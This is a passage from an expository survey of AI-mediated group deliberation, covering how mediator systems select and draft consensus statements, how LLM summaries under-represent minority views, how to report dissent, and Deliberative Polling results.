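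Tessler and colleagues suggest that a mediator could keep a range of possible preferences for each member, with a probability for each, instead of a single best guess. This would especially help a group with a unanimity rule. If the estimates of Kim's preferences were very uncertain, the software could ask her a question before choosing a draft.

### What changing the welfare function did

Unlike most researchers, Bakker and colleagues tested several welfare functions on real people. Their 3,211 UK participants, in groups of four or five, wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. As in the Habermas Machine, one language model wrote 16 drafts and another predicted how members would react to them, but the researchers used a welfare function to choose the winner. Members then rated the winning draft from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

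In the main tests, the system chose drafts by the mean. About half the rounds were divisive, with members starting on different sides. In 40.8% of these, a draft won unanimous consent. Bakker and colleagues count consent as unanimous when every participant at least somewhat agrees, the same threshold as in the library example. The rate was 31.9% for the same drafting model without the selection step, and 31.6% or 33.8% for an untrained model working from written instructions, depending on whether the instructions included examples. Choosing between drafts seems to help a good deal, even when the selection rule isn't aimed at unanimity.

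Drafts might win unanimous consent less often in a real vote. Each system offered two drafts per round, and a round seems to have counted as a success if either draft got everyone's consent. The formula for consent also leaves out neutral ratings, so a member who neither agreed nor disagreed may not have counted against a draft, but would have blocked it under a unanimity rule that requires every member's approval. The participants also didn't have to live with the result.

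A draft with a good average rating can still fail. In one published example, four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home. Three opposed a ban and one wanted smoking banned everywhere. The chosen draft said smoking should be banned in public places but people should decide for themselves at home. The three opponents rated it 5, 7 and 7, and the supporter of a ban rated it 3. The mean rating was 5.5, and the draft would have passed under majority rule, but the supporter could have blocked it under unanimity.

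If a different selection rule could prevent this, choosing drafts by the minimum should raise the lowest ratings. In a further experiment, Bakker and colleagues chose drafts by the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum, and had participants rate all three. None of the three kinds of draft scored best on the measure used to choose it. The only difference that chance couldn't easily explain was that drafts chosen by the mean scored better on the minimum than drafts chosen by the minimum.

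Bakker and colleagues think this is partly because choosing by the mean already lifts the lowest ratings. In a group of five, raising one member's rating from 2 to 5 raises the mean by 0.6, which may be enough to decide between similar drafts. The different functions would then often favour the same kind of draft.

The drafts may also have been too alike. All 16 came from the same model and the same opinions, and they varied mainly because the model read those opinions in different orders. If a mediator writes 16 versions of draft C, every selection rule will pick a version of draft C. The Habermas Machine may have the same limitation, since Tessler and colleagues say it had no special mechanism for producing varied drafts beyond avoiding exact duplicates. They recommend drafts that try out different compromises and lean towards different views.

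Another possible cause is that Bakker and colleagues trained the predicting model on pairs of drafts rated by the same person, so it learned which draft a person would prefer but not how that person's rating would compare with somebody else's. Suppose all its predictions for Kim came out two points too low. The training wouldn't correct this, because Kim's order of preference would still be right. The mean would still pick the same draft, since every draft would lose the same amount. The minimum could easily pick a different one, because Kim would look like the least satisfied member almost every time, and the software would choose mostly by her predicted ratings. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

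Training data can limit a mediator even more severely. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results showing that, if each person compares only one pair of texts, the answers aren't enough to determine which text a more egalitarian function should rank higher. Bakker and colleagues were better placed because they had up to 15 pairs from each participant per question. But a company that trained a mediator on one choice between two answers from each ordinary user would have no basis for claiming that the mediator protects the worst-off member.

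The null result therefore shows only that changing the formula at the end made no reliable difference when the earlier steps stayed the same, so the selection rule could still matter. The drafting model, Chinchilla, is also far weaker than current models, which can probably produce a wider range of compromises if a designer asks for them.

### Writing for the least satisfied member

If finished drafts are too similar, a mediator could try to serve the worst-off member while it is still writing. Blair and Larson (2025) do this in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* by taking every member into account when choosing each token (a word or part of a word).

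Each member is represented by a language model that is given the member's opinion and predicts the wording of a statement that matches it. At each step in writing a draft, every model assigns a probability to each possible next word. A member's score for the whole draft is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities their model assigned to the words used. The search looks for the draft whose lowest member score is as high as possible.

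Suppose a draft begins "The library should". Gita's stand-in gives "open" a probability of 0.6 and "consider" 0.2, while Kim's gives them 0.05 and 0.2. A search that compared only the next word would pick "consider", because its lowest probability for either member is 0.2, compared with 0.05 for "open". Choosing every word this way produces a draft with no definite proposal. Kim might prefer "open for a three-month trial" to "consider opening", but a search that rejects "open" never evaluates the words that could follow it.

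Blair and Larson therefore tried two methods that look further ahead. The first allows two options at each step and examines every resulting continuation up to four words ahead before choosing the next word. The second, beam search, keeps the four most promising unfinished drafts, extends each of them, and again keeps the best four.

They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a stand-in seems to be choosing between at each step. A low perplexity means the text is close to what the stand-in would have written. For each draft, they reported the perplexity for the member it suited worst. Beam search averaged 2.87, and looking four words ahead averaged 4.18. Picking the best of four finished drafts gave 6.35, and a version of the Habermas Machine built on the same small model gave 9.67. The original machine's own statements scored 15.69.

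These averages come from only three questions, with three runs of each method on each question. The same model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote the new drafts, guided the search and scored the results. Unlike the Habermas Machine, beam search was optimising almost exactly what the test measured.

Further tests in the paper's appendix are less favourable to the search. They used five questions and a different drafting model, Gemma 2 9B. A third model, GPT-4.1, also ranked the six methods on each member's behalf. The last column shows the average of the worst rank any member gave each method. Lower numbers are better in every column.

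| Method | Worst-off member, marked by Gemma | Worst-off member, marked by Llama | Worst rank out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 finished drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 finished drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Looking ahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |
| Habermas Machine method, 5 drafts | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |

Writing 50 complete drafts and choosing the one that was best for the worst-off member beat word-by-word beam search on every measure. Beam search came close only when the same model wrote and scored the draft.

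The appendix also gives some evidence that the selection rule can matter. With the Habermas Machine's method, the worst-off member's perplexity stayed at about 15.5 as the number of drafts rose from one to 50. When the software instead picked the best draft for that member, perplexity fell from 18.6 with one draft to 7.4 with 50. Extra drafts helped only when the software selected for the quality that the test measured. Bakker and colleagues found no such benefit with real people, who don't necessarily approve of the text that is most predictable to a stand-in.

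Blair and Larson checked this link on data from 42 people who had each written about abortion and rated five statements. People tended to give higher ratings to statements that had a higher likelihood under their stand-ins. The correlation was stronger when the stand-in was given more of the person's opinion, but Blair and Larson describe it as still somewhat low even with the full opinion. People did not rate the drafts that the search produced.

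Perplexity may also favor empty writing. In a test with the opinions of 41 people from Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county, beam search produced a draft about broad needs such as housing, roads and being welcoming to all, with a perplexity of 3.29. The Habermas Machine's method produced a draft that named traffic cameras, arts education and protection for renters, with a perplexity of 14.08. Generic phrases are predictable for every stand-in, whether or not the residents would vote for them.

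Blair and Larson also propose a fair lottery, which gives each possible statement a probability instead of choosing one. The probabilities maximise the product of the members' expected benefits. If three board members want only a statement in favour of Sunday opening and two want only a statement against, the lottery gives the statements a 60% and a 40% chance. No group of members could then do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and dividing it among the statements as it liked. A mediator that always chose the statement in favour would fail this test, because the two opponents could do better by giving their 40% share to the statement against.

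The lottery is fair before the draw, but the board still has to vote on the statement drawn. Under unanimity both statements would fail, and under majority rule the lottery would produce a losing text 40% of the time. A lottery makes more sense for a group that issues many statements and wants everyone to have a turn. It is also hard to compute, because the number of possible statements grows exponentially with their length. Blair and Larson tested it on artificial texts of four steps with three options at each, and suggest limiting longer texts to a smaller set of candidates. They advise treating the output of all their methods as material for discussion, not as a binding decision.

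### Who gains from repeated revision

A mediator can also choose a draft, collect objections, revise it and choose again. Any bias in the selection rule could then build up over the rounds. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, simulated this process with AI agents standing in for 138 members of the Swiss parliament from six parties. Each agent drew on its lawmaker's speeches and votes from 2003 to 2023. The agents in each party worked on a joint statement about twelve proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026.

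In each of five rounds, a mediator wrote four short drafts. Every agent wrote what each draft got right, left out or distorted, and gave each one a one-sentence verdict that the software converted into a rating from 1 to 5. The draft with the highest mean rating became the party's statement for that round, and the mediator used the agents' comments on it to write the next four drafts.

Choosing by the mean favours large factions. In a party with ten agents in one faction and three in another, suppose the small faction rates the current statement at 3. One revision would raise each rating in the large faction by 0.4, adding 4 points in total. Another would raise each rating in the small faction by 1, adding 3. The first revision has the higher mean, so the next round starts from a statement that pleases the large faction slightly more. The comments counteract this, because the small faction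 can point out in every round that its concern is missing. In the Habermas Machine, one round of critiques increased the minority's weight.

Gudiño-Rosero measured coverage, the share of a party's factions whose average rating for a statement was at least 3.75, counting all factions equally regardless of size. The table shows how often the fifth-round drafts covered clearly more factions than the party's own press release. The second column uses ratings from the agents built from past records, and the third uses ratings from models given the lawmakers' speeches on the proposal itself.

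| Party | Better than the press release, rated from past records | Better than the press release, rated from speeches |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

Factions in the parties of the left and centre gained most often, perhaps partly because the agents understood some parties better than others. The agents' ratings of press releases correlated fairly well with ratings based on speeches for the Social Democrats (0.68), but hardly at all for the right-wing Swiss People's Party (0.22). This can't be the whole explanation, because the Centre had a correlation of only 0.25 and still did very well.

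These results provide little evidence about the effect of repetition, because they compare the fifth round with a press release and not with the first round. The gains may have come from having a mediator at all. A press release is also a weak baseline, since parties write them partly to persuade voters and to look united. The results don't test the selection rule either, because Gudiño-Rosero averaged coverage over all four drafts in a round instead of taking the one with the highest mean. To find out who gains from revision, a researcher could track each faction's rating of the adopted draft across rounds, and compare selection by the mean rating with selection by the least satisfied faction's rating.

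Gudiño-Rosero tried giving each faction its own mediator, whose statement went to a central mediator for the whole party. This improved coverage for the Greens and the Centre but reduced it for the other parties tested. So letting small factions write their own text first doesn't guarantee that the combined text will keep what they wrote.

### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to give groups the same AI mediator and tell some that they will decide by majority and others that they need unanimity. A search of papers from June 2025 onwards found no experiment that did this.

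The closest study is *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which varied what the AI did but kept the decision rule the same. It placed 96 people in Korea in groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior member who disagreed with them. In some groups the AI posted its own arguments against the emerging majority view, in others it passed on the junior member's points, and the rest had no AI. Across all conditions, groups followed the seniors' preference 80% of the time. An AI that speaks up for a minority may change little if the majority doesn't need the minority's vote. But no group required unanimity, so the experiment can't show whether a veto would have made the seniors listen.

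A better experiment would vary both the decision rule and the selection rule. Under each decision rule, half the groups would see the draft with the highest predicted mean, and the other half would see the draft most likely to pass. The vote would need real consequences, such as how to spend a sum of money, so that members had a reason to refuse.

Researchers can't get the same answer by using ratings from old experiments to count how many drafts would have passed under each rule, because the rule also affects what members write and how they rate the drafts.

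## Reporting disagreement in AI summaries

Members vote to choose among the drafts discussed so far. Before voting, they may also want a summary of who disagrees and about what, and outsiders may want one afterwards. A language model can write such a summary in seconds, but it can also leave out a minority's views.

### How a summary loses a minority

Suppose the library asks 100 residents about its opening hours. Sixty want it to open on Sundays, 20 would prefer it to stay open later on weekday evenings, 12 object to making staff work on Sundays, and 8 would rather spend the money on books.

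A model could write "residents want Sunday opening" and omit the other 40 residents. It could add that "some residents raised concerns", which is true but doesn't show whether four people or 40 raised them, or what the concerns are. Or it could report that 40 residents oppose Sunday opening, which merges three positions that call for different responses. Running Sundays with volunteers might satisfy the 12 who are worried about staff, but it wouldn't help the 20 who want to come on a weekday evening.

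The order of the comments could matter too. If a model gives more weight to the start of a long document, it may leave a late objection out of the summary.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, by Shenzhe Zhu, Shu Yang and colleagues, measured some of these losses. The researchers collected 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping and health insurance, and had five language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people gave their own opinion and then rated a summary, partly on how well it reflected their perspective. The researchers trained a small model to predict these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

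To study people with minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries were worse at representing the people who answered yes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap reached 0.08 for a question about tariffs and was about 0.02 for a question about how AI had changed people's lives. Because of how the researchers rescaled the ratings, 0.08 equals about 0.6 of a point on the raters' original five-point scale.

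They then looked at all ten questions, this time counting an opinion as a minority view if its text was unlike the others. The average gap was 0.036, or about 0.3 of a point, compared with 0.001 for groups of the same size picked at random. The gap for minority views ranged only from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, which included a tiny open model and GPT-5. All 18 date from 2025 or earlier, but the gap hardly varied with model size, so it may not disappear in newer models.

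Some of this gap would exist even in a fair summary. If 90 people out of 100 hold one view, an accurate summary gives that view most of the space, and the other ten will find less of their own view in it. The average also doesn't show how the loss is spread. A gap of 0.3 of a point could mean that everyone in the minority is slightly less well represented, or that one in ten of them loses three points because the summary leaves them out. The scores are also predictions, and their correlation with people's actual ratings was only about 0.5. The bias is probably real, but its size is uncertain. It isn't inevitable, since the Habermas Machine's first statements gave minorities about their proportional weight.

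The evidence that input order biases models is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In a test of two models on up to 1,000 comments, reported in an appendix, comments near the start did no better or worse than those near the end. Order can still affect an individual summary, as it did the drafts in Bakker and colleagues' experiments. A mediator can easily check for this by summarising the comments several times, shuffling them each time, and looking for views that appear in only some of the summaries.

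The summaries' scores rose until the models had about 100 opinions, then levelled off. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, still favour using language models to summarise thousands of contributions, because a model can do the work of teams of trained facilitators at little extra cost per participant. But they say keeping minority perspectives in the result is hard. Pei and Pentland also co-wrote the study of the 18 models.

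### Simulated groups agree too much

A system can also overstate agreement by simulating a group's discussion instead of summarising what its members wrote. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), Tengfei Shao re-ran 100 real discussions with language-model agents in place of the people.

The groups had been working on a well-known logic puzzle in which people see four cards and a rule, such as "a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other", and choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The correct choice is the vowel and the odd number. Each person had answered alone before the discussion. Shao created one agent per person and started it from that person's answer, right or wrong. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, either in its ordinary chat mode or in one that reasons at length before answering.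 Shao then counted the groups whose members all ended with the same answer.

| Groups compared | People | Agents, chat mode | Agents, reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 groups | 24% | 86% | 96% |
| The 45 groups in which every person spoke | 51% | 85% | 96% |

The first row exaggerates the difference. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, and the records kept the last answer they had selected, so one silent member could prevent a group from being counted as reaching consensus. The second row is fairer. Shao chose that comparison after seeing the results, but another adjustment using only the answers people submitted gave almost the same gaps of 34 and 44 percentage points.

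Agreement among the agents was a poor sign that they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", the reasoning agents still agreed in 99% of groups, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. In chat mode, seeing one another's messages raised the share of groups in which all agents gave the same answer from 31% to 87%.

Each of these agents wrote new messages based on one person's starting answer, and none summarised what real people had written. The experiment therefore doesn't measure whether a mediator that reads five real opinions will overstate their agreement. It is more directly relevant to systems like Habermolt, where agents take part for absent users, and to any mediator that tests a draft by simulating the members' discussion of it.

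When a question has no right answer, simulated groups may instead agree less than real ones. Shao repeated the procedure with five classroom groups, 20 people in all, who had discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The agents moved less from their starting opinions than the people had. Five groups are too few to settle the question, but the result is a reason not to correct for the bias by simply assuming that real groups agree less than simulated ones.

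### Several statements instead of one

When a group disagrees, a single text has to leave somebody out or become vague. A mediator can instead offer a slate, which is a set of statements that represent different parts of the group. The statements can contradict one another, so the mediator doesn't need to find wording that covers everyone.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, proposed a test of whether a slate is fair, which they call balanced justified representation. For *n* people and *k* statements, the test matches each person with one statement, so that every statement gets the same number of people, *n*/*k*, give or take rounding. The slate fails if there is some group of at least *n*/*k* people, and some other statement, such that:

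- everyone in the group would rate the other statement at or above a certain level;
- everyone in the group rates the statement they were matched with below that level.

With 100 residents and five statements, each statement is assigned to 20 people. Suppose the 20 who want later weekday evenings would all rate "stay open until nine on weekdays" a 5 on a scale from 0 to 6. The slate fails if all five of its statements are about Sundays and none of the 20 would rate their assigned statement above a 2. The 60 who want Sunday opening can claim three statements, which might differ on the hours or on who should staff them.

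With five statements, a group needs 20 people to claim one. The 12 who object to Sunday work and the 8 who want more books are each too few, but together they can claim a statement if there is a text they would all rate highly, such as "do not open on Sundays". That text would leave out both groups' reasons. With ten statements, ten people would be enough, so the 12 could have their own.

Fish and colleagues give a procedure that always passes the test. For 100 people and five statements, it works as follows.

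1. Among the people not yet matched, find the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. Match that statement with the 20 people who rate it highest, and set them aside.
3. Repeat until there are five statements.

It works because all 20 people who want later evenings are still available at the start of the first round that matches any of them. Their own statement is therefore a candidate, with a 20th-highest rating of at least 5. The procedure chooses a statement whose 20th-highest rating is at least as high, so everyone it matches in that round, including at least one of the 20, rates the chosen statement 5 or higher.

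Even with this guarantee, the other 19 could in principle end up with statements they dislike. The guarantee also assumes a model that always writes the best possible statement and predicts every rating correctly. In Fish and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale.

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) worked out how much such errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose predicted ratings can be off by one point, and the statements the model writes can fall one point short of the best available. A prediction error counts twice, so if all members of a group could have had a statement they rated 6, the method guarantees only that at least one of them gets a statement they rate 3 or higher. If the model also finds statements with only four fifths of the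 possible supporters, a group needs 25 people instead of 20 to get this guarantee. These are worst cases, and the method did much better in simulations. But Boehmer and colleagues also prove that no other method could guarantee a smaller loss in ratings.

The revised guarantee applies to words instead of statements. If nine people hold one view and a tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would include everybody but suggest an even split. Under the revised guarantee, the nine get 90% of the words. If the library allows 200 words for its 100 residents, each resident in effect controls two, so 20 residents can claim a 40-word statement.

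### How well slates represented people

Fish and colleagues tried their method on abortion policy. They surveyed 100 US residents and used GPT-4o to turn the answers into five statements. Three were clearly pro-choice and one was clearly pro-life. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

A new sample of 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers matched 20 people with each one. Of the 100, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels. Only one person felt less than "well" represented.

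The result is encouraging, but it is partly due to the researchers matching people to statements after seeing their ratings, in the way that made the average rating as high as possible. A much simpler method came close. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the answers and asked for five statements, 78 people were in the top two levels and three felt less than well represented. Most of the benefit may therefore come from having five statements at all.

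The researchers also looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by the same statement from the rival slate. The largest such group had five people in the test of the researchers' own slate and nine in the test of the simpler one. A slate would fail if such a group reached 20 people, so neither came close to failing, although the check covered only the ten statements that people had rated.

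Boehmer and colleagues tested their version on patients' reviews of two kinds of drugs and on 41 residents' suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The average predicted rating was between 3.4 and 3.9 out of 6, compared with 2.8 to 3.1 when GPT-4o read all the comments and wrote a slate in one step. GPT-4o made these predictions, and no patients or residents gave ratings themselves. It used a different method from the one that had helped to choose the statements, and the two methods often gave different results.

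For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants check the slate by voting on it and on one another's statements. The group would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a large enough group with a shared complaint. This would catch some failures without anyone having to trust the model's predictions.

Slates make more sense for 100 residents than for the five-member library board. Two members who agree can claim a statement only if the slate has at least three, and a lone member can claim one only if it has five. With five statements, the board could just read the original opinions instead. A slate also gives the board no proposal to adopt, so someone still has to draft one. Under unanimity rule, that proposal must satisfy even people whose views were too rare to be included on the slate.

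### Saying where a group agrees and where it splits

A mediator can also write one report that lists the points of agreement and disagreement and gives a number for each. For the library board, the main part might look like this.

| Question | Yes | No | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do working parents need weekend access? | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Should the library open every Sunday? | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Should staff have to work on Sundays? | 1 | 3 | 1 |
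| Would you accept a three-month trial with volunteers? | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The board can see from this that its members disagree less about Sundays than about who would have to work. The numbers also replace words like "some" and "most", which are easy to misread. The numbers should come from members' own answers, not from a model's guess about what a paragraph implies. The model then has to find the questions that show where members disagree, which is harder than it looks. If it had asked only the second question, the board would have seen only a three-to-two split.

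Larger consultations already do something like this. Governments in Taiwan and elsewhere have used Polis, an online platform where participants submit short statements and vote on one another's. The platform then produces a report that highlights statements representing different viewpoints, according to Boehmer and colleagues.

Some newer systems are designed to report when a discussion ends without agreement. In *KITA AI*, Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026) describe one for policymakers. A language model proposes a list of people whom a policy would affect, and agents playing those people debate the policy. An agent must quote any argument it objects to. If the agents don't agree, the system reports the rival positions with the reasons for each, and assesses them by several standards, such as the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.

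The people in these debates are imaginary. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating the output as a public consultation, and they give no figures on how well it matches real disagreements. They also point out that later steps can't recover a voice missing from the original list. The system could help a council think of objections before it asks residents, but it can't show how many residents hold them.

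One of its rules, that an agent concedes any objection it doesn't answer, would be risky with real people. A fifth of the people in the logic-puzzle groups never posted anything, and a mediator that took their silence as agreement would have reported a consensus the group had not expressed.

*From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) offers a useful template for reporting disagreement. Four agents with different roles, such as challenging assumptions or combining ideas, discuss a problem for a limited number of rounds. The process always ends with a "decision packet" that contains the chosen option, the remaining objections, a minority report and the conditions for reopening the question.

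In tests on 45 tasks, 98% of the runs produced a minority report. That figure mostly confirms that the software followed its instructions, and it doesn't show whether the reports were accurate or useful. The system also used about 62 times as much text as a single agent, whose answers scored higher overall. The agents did best on tasks where each held part of the information, which is closer to a real committee's situation.

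### What a dissent report is for under each rule

Under a unanimity rule, a dissent report shows the group which objection it has to meet. Suppose four board members approve a draft and Kim doesn't. "One member would approve if nobody had to work more than one Sunday a month" gives the others a specific change to consider, while "One member has concerns about staffing" doesn't. The number of people who share the objection hardly matters, because one is enough to block the draft. But the group needs to know whether the objection concerns a fact, the wording or something the member stands to lose, since each calls for a different response.

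Some objections can't be met. If Kim would refuse any form of Sunday opening, the report should make that clear so that the board can stop revising and either keep the status quo or turn to another question. If the draft passes, nobody has voted against it, but some members may still have doubts. Recording those doubts helps guard against pseudoconsensus.

The Snohomish recommendation on replacing county workers with AI fell one vote short of the required supermajority, so persuading any one of the six members who didn't support it would have been enough. A report that grouped the six by their reasons would have shown which objection was easiest to meet.

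Under majority rule, the three members who support a proposal don't have to satisfy the other two. But a dissent report can still inform them before the vote, since one of them may be unsure or may not know that a trial at another branch drew few visitors. The number of dissenters matters more than under unanimity, because members can use it to see how close the vote is and whether changing their mind could change the result.

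After the vote, the losing side has the report as a record. If two members predicted that hardly anyone would come on Sundays and they turn out to be right, they can point to what they said. Prakash's conditions for reopening a decision would make this record more useful. The board could agree to look again if fewer than 30 people a day came in the first three months. The winners may be happy to agree to this, since they lose nothing if they are right.

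Members who lose a vote should approve the wording of their own dissent. The majority has little reason to word it carefully, and a model trained to write texts that most people like may soften it. In the Habermas Machine, everyone ranks the same statements, so a majority could choose how the minority's view appears. A mediator could instead draft the dissent only from what the dissenters wrote and show it to them before anyone else.

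### When only one person objects

Reporting dissent can expose the dissenter it is meant to help. If a summary tells a library board that four members approve and one objects, the four can work out that Kim objected by telling each other their positions. Including her reason may identify her even sooner, for instance if it concerns small children and she is the only member who has them. The danger is greatest under unanimity, because the others know that one person's objection alone is blocking a decision.

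Survey organisations often protect respondents by not reporting results for very small groups. Similarly, a mediator summarising the views of 100 residents could report only those held by, say, at least five people. On a board that needs every vote, the same rule would hide a single member's objection, which the board has to address before it can reach a decision.

Another remedy is for the AI to raise a member's objection as its own. Lee (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, designed a system in which a member privately tells a language model what they disagree with. The model rewords the point and presents it to the group as a devil's advocate, so the others don't know that a member holds that view.

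When researchers in Korea had an AI relay junior members' dissent to the group, the juniors felt less safe speaking up than they did without the AI. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) appears to give a fuller account of this experiment, which was described earlier. Juniors' average score for psychological safety was 3.17 with the AI and 4.25 without it. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," and many juniors said the group had dismissed or overlooked their messages.

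*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* concludes from this work that anonymity can get people to contribute more while making them feel that the contribution is no longer theirs. Under unanimity, the group would have a better reason to listen to an objection, but only if it knew that a real member held it. A mediator that presents a member's objection as its own hides that fact and misleads the group about the source, and members who find out may stop trusting the mediator.

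Objections that the AI comes up with itself may give dissenters better cover. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), groups were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when an AI argued against the emerging view, and the improvement was especially clear for members in the minority. A member's dissent is less conspicuous when someone else has already objected. But the board can't learn what Kim needs from an objection the AI invented.

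A mediator could also hide who objects by asking all five members to write down the strongest objection to the draft, whether or not they agree with it. It could separately ask each member in private how they would vote and what would change their mind. The group would see five objections, and only the mediator would know which one was blocking the draft.

The mediator also needs to ask what it may pass on. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) similarly separated what language-model agents said privately from what they told the group. In each round, an agent gave one answer that nobody else would see and another for the group, and chose whether to share a piece of its own information. A board member could tell the mediator everything but let it reveal only the visitor figures, or only the change she wants.

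Kim might choose to sign her objection so that colleagues can ask her about it. If she would rather stay anonymous, the mediator can add a limit of one Sunday a month to the next draft without mentioning that anyone asked for it. This protects her well if the others accept the change. But they won't know why the limit is there, and one of them may propose cutting it in the next round.

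## Deliberative Polling and deliberation without a required agreement

A group can also deliberate without having to approve anything. In Deliberative Polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, a random sample of the public discusses an issue, and each person then says privately what they think. Organisers have run more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to *What is Deliberative Polling®?* by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs.

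### A weekend with no verdict

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, a well-documented poll held in Dallas in September 2019.

1. A survey organisation recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters from around the United States, who rated 47 policy proposals from 0 ("strongly oppose") to 10 ("strongly favor").
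2. The voters received briefing materials with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views had checked these for balance.
3. The organisers assigned people at random to groups of about 13. Each group had a moderator, whose job was to bring out the arguments on both sides without hinting at a personal view.
4. Each group agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.
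5. Before going home, everyone answered the original questions again in a confidential questionnaire.

A control group of 844 people answered the same questions at about the same times, but had no briefing and no organised discussion.

The groups had to agree only on what to ask the experts. They did not vote on the proposals, even by a show of hands. Fishkin and colleagues argue that this frees people from pressure to go along with the group. If a consensus forms, it will show up in the questionnaires.

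Deliberative Polling removes two sources of pressure to conform. Participants answer privately, so nobody can see a member disagree with the group, and there is no verdict that requires that member's agreement. A secret ballot would give a jury only the first protection, since eleven jurors who need a twelfth vote will keep arguing until they get it. Some pressure must remain even in a Deliberative Poll, because participants spend a weekend with the same dozen others and can tell which way most of them lean.

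### How far opinions moved

Fishkin and colleagues focused on 26 proposals that split the parties sharply. On each, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans started at opposite ends of the scale, and the majorities of the two parties were on opposite sides. These are the average ratings for five of the 26.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
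|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 | 3.8 → 2.3 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children (DACA) | 8.7 → 9.3 | 4.6 → 6.1 | 4.1 → 3.1 |
| More visas for low-skilled workers | 7.3 → 8.2 | 4.5 → 6.4 | 2.8 → 1.8 |
| Require zero-emission vehicles | 6.9 → 6.1 | 3.3 → 3.2 | 3.7 → 2.9 |
| A Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 | 4.6 → 5.0 |

The share of Republicans who wanted fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The control group hardly changed, so news events that autumn can't explain the shift. The parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26 proposals, according to Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from the centre that houses Fishkin's lab. They moved slightly further apart on the Green New Deal, though that could be chance.

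People who began at the ends of the scale moved furthest. Republicans who had given the refugee proposal a 10 ended at 6.5 on average. Part of that shift would have happened without deliberation, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one when asked again. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) measured this drift in two forums that Stanford researchers ran for Meta and found it only slightly stronger among people who had deliberated than among controls. In Dallas, however, nearly all the changes on immigration remained significant when compared with the control group.

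The effect on opinions doesn't seem to have lasted. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), a teaching page about the Dallas event, reports more moderate attitudes in the short run and more civic engagement in the long run. It also includes a question for students about why participants "ultimately went back to their old views".

A more recent poll brought 175 registered voters to Philadelphia. In Stanford CDDRL's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides, Reduce Polarization*, Fishkin says that the participants "consistently depolarized" on divisive issues. Support for more low-skilled visas rose from 25% to 50%, but the gap between the parties grew from 32 points to 39, as support rose from 41% to 69% among Democrats and from 9% to 30% among Republicans. This is hardly an example of a divide closing, although with so few people from each party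 the widening could be chance, and the parties' average ratings may still have moved closer. Support for defending Taiwan against a Chinese invasion rose from 35% to 69%, and Democrats again moved further than Republicans (40 points against 30).

The announcement mentions no control group. This matters less for support for visas, which a weekend's news is unlikely to double. It matters more for the share of people who said they respected opposing political views, which rose from 72% to 91%. Some may have said so because they had been thanked for it all weekend. An October 2025 poll on AI regulation did have controls. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants and 273 controls across the country, plus 52 participants and 67 controls in Colorado.

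### Why discussion can also push groups apart

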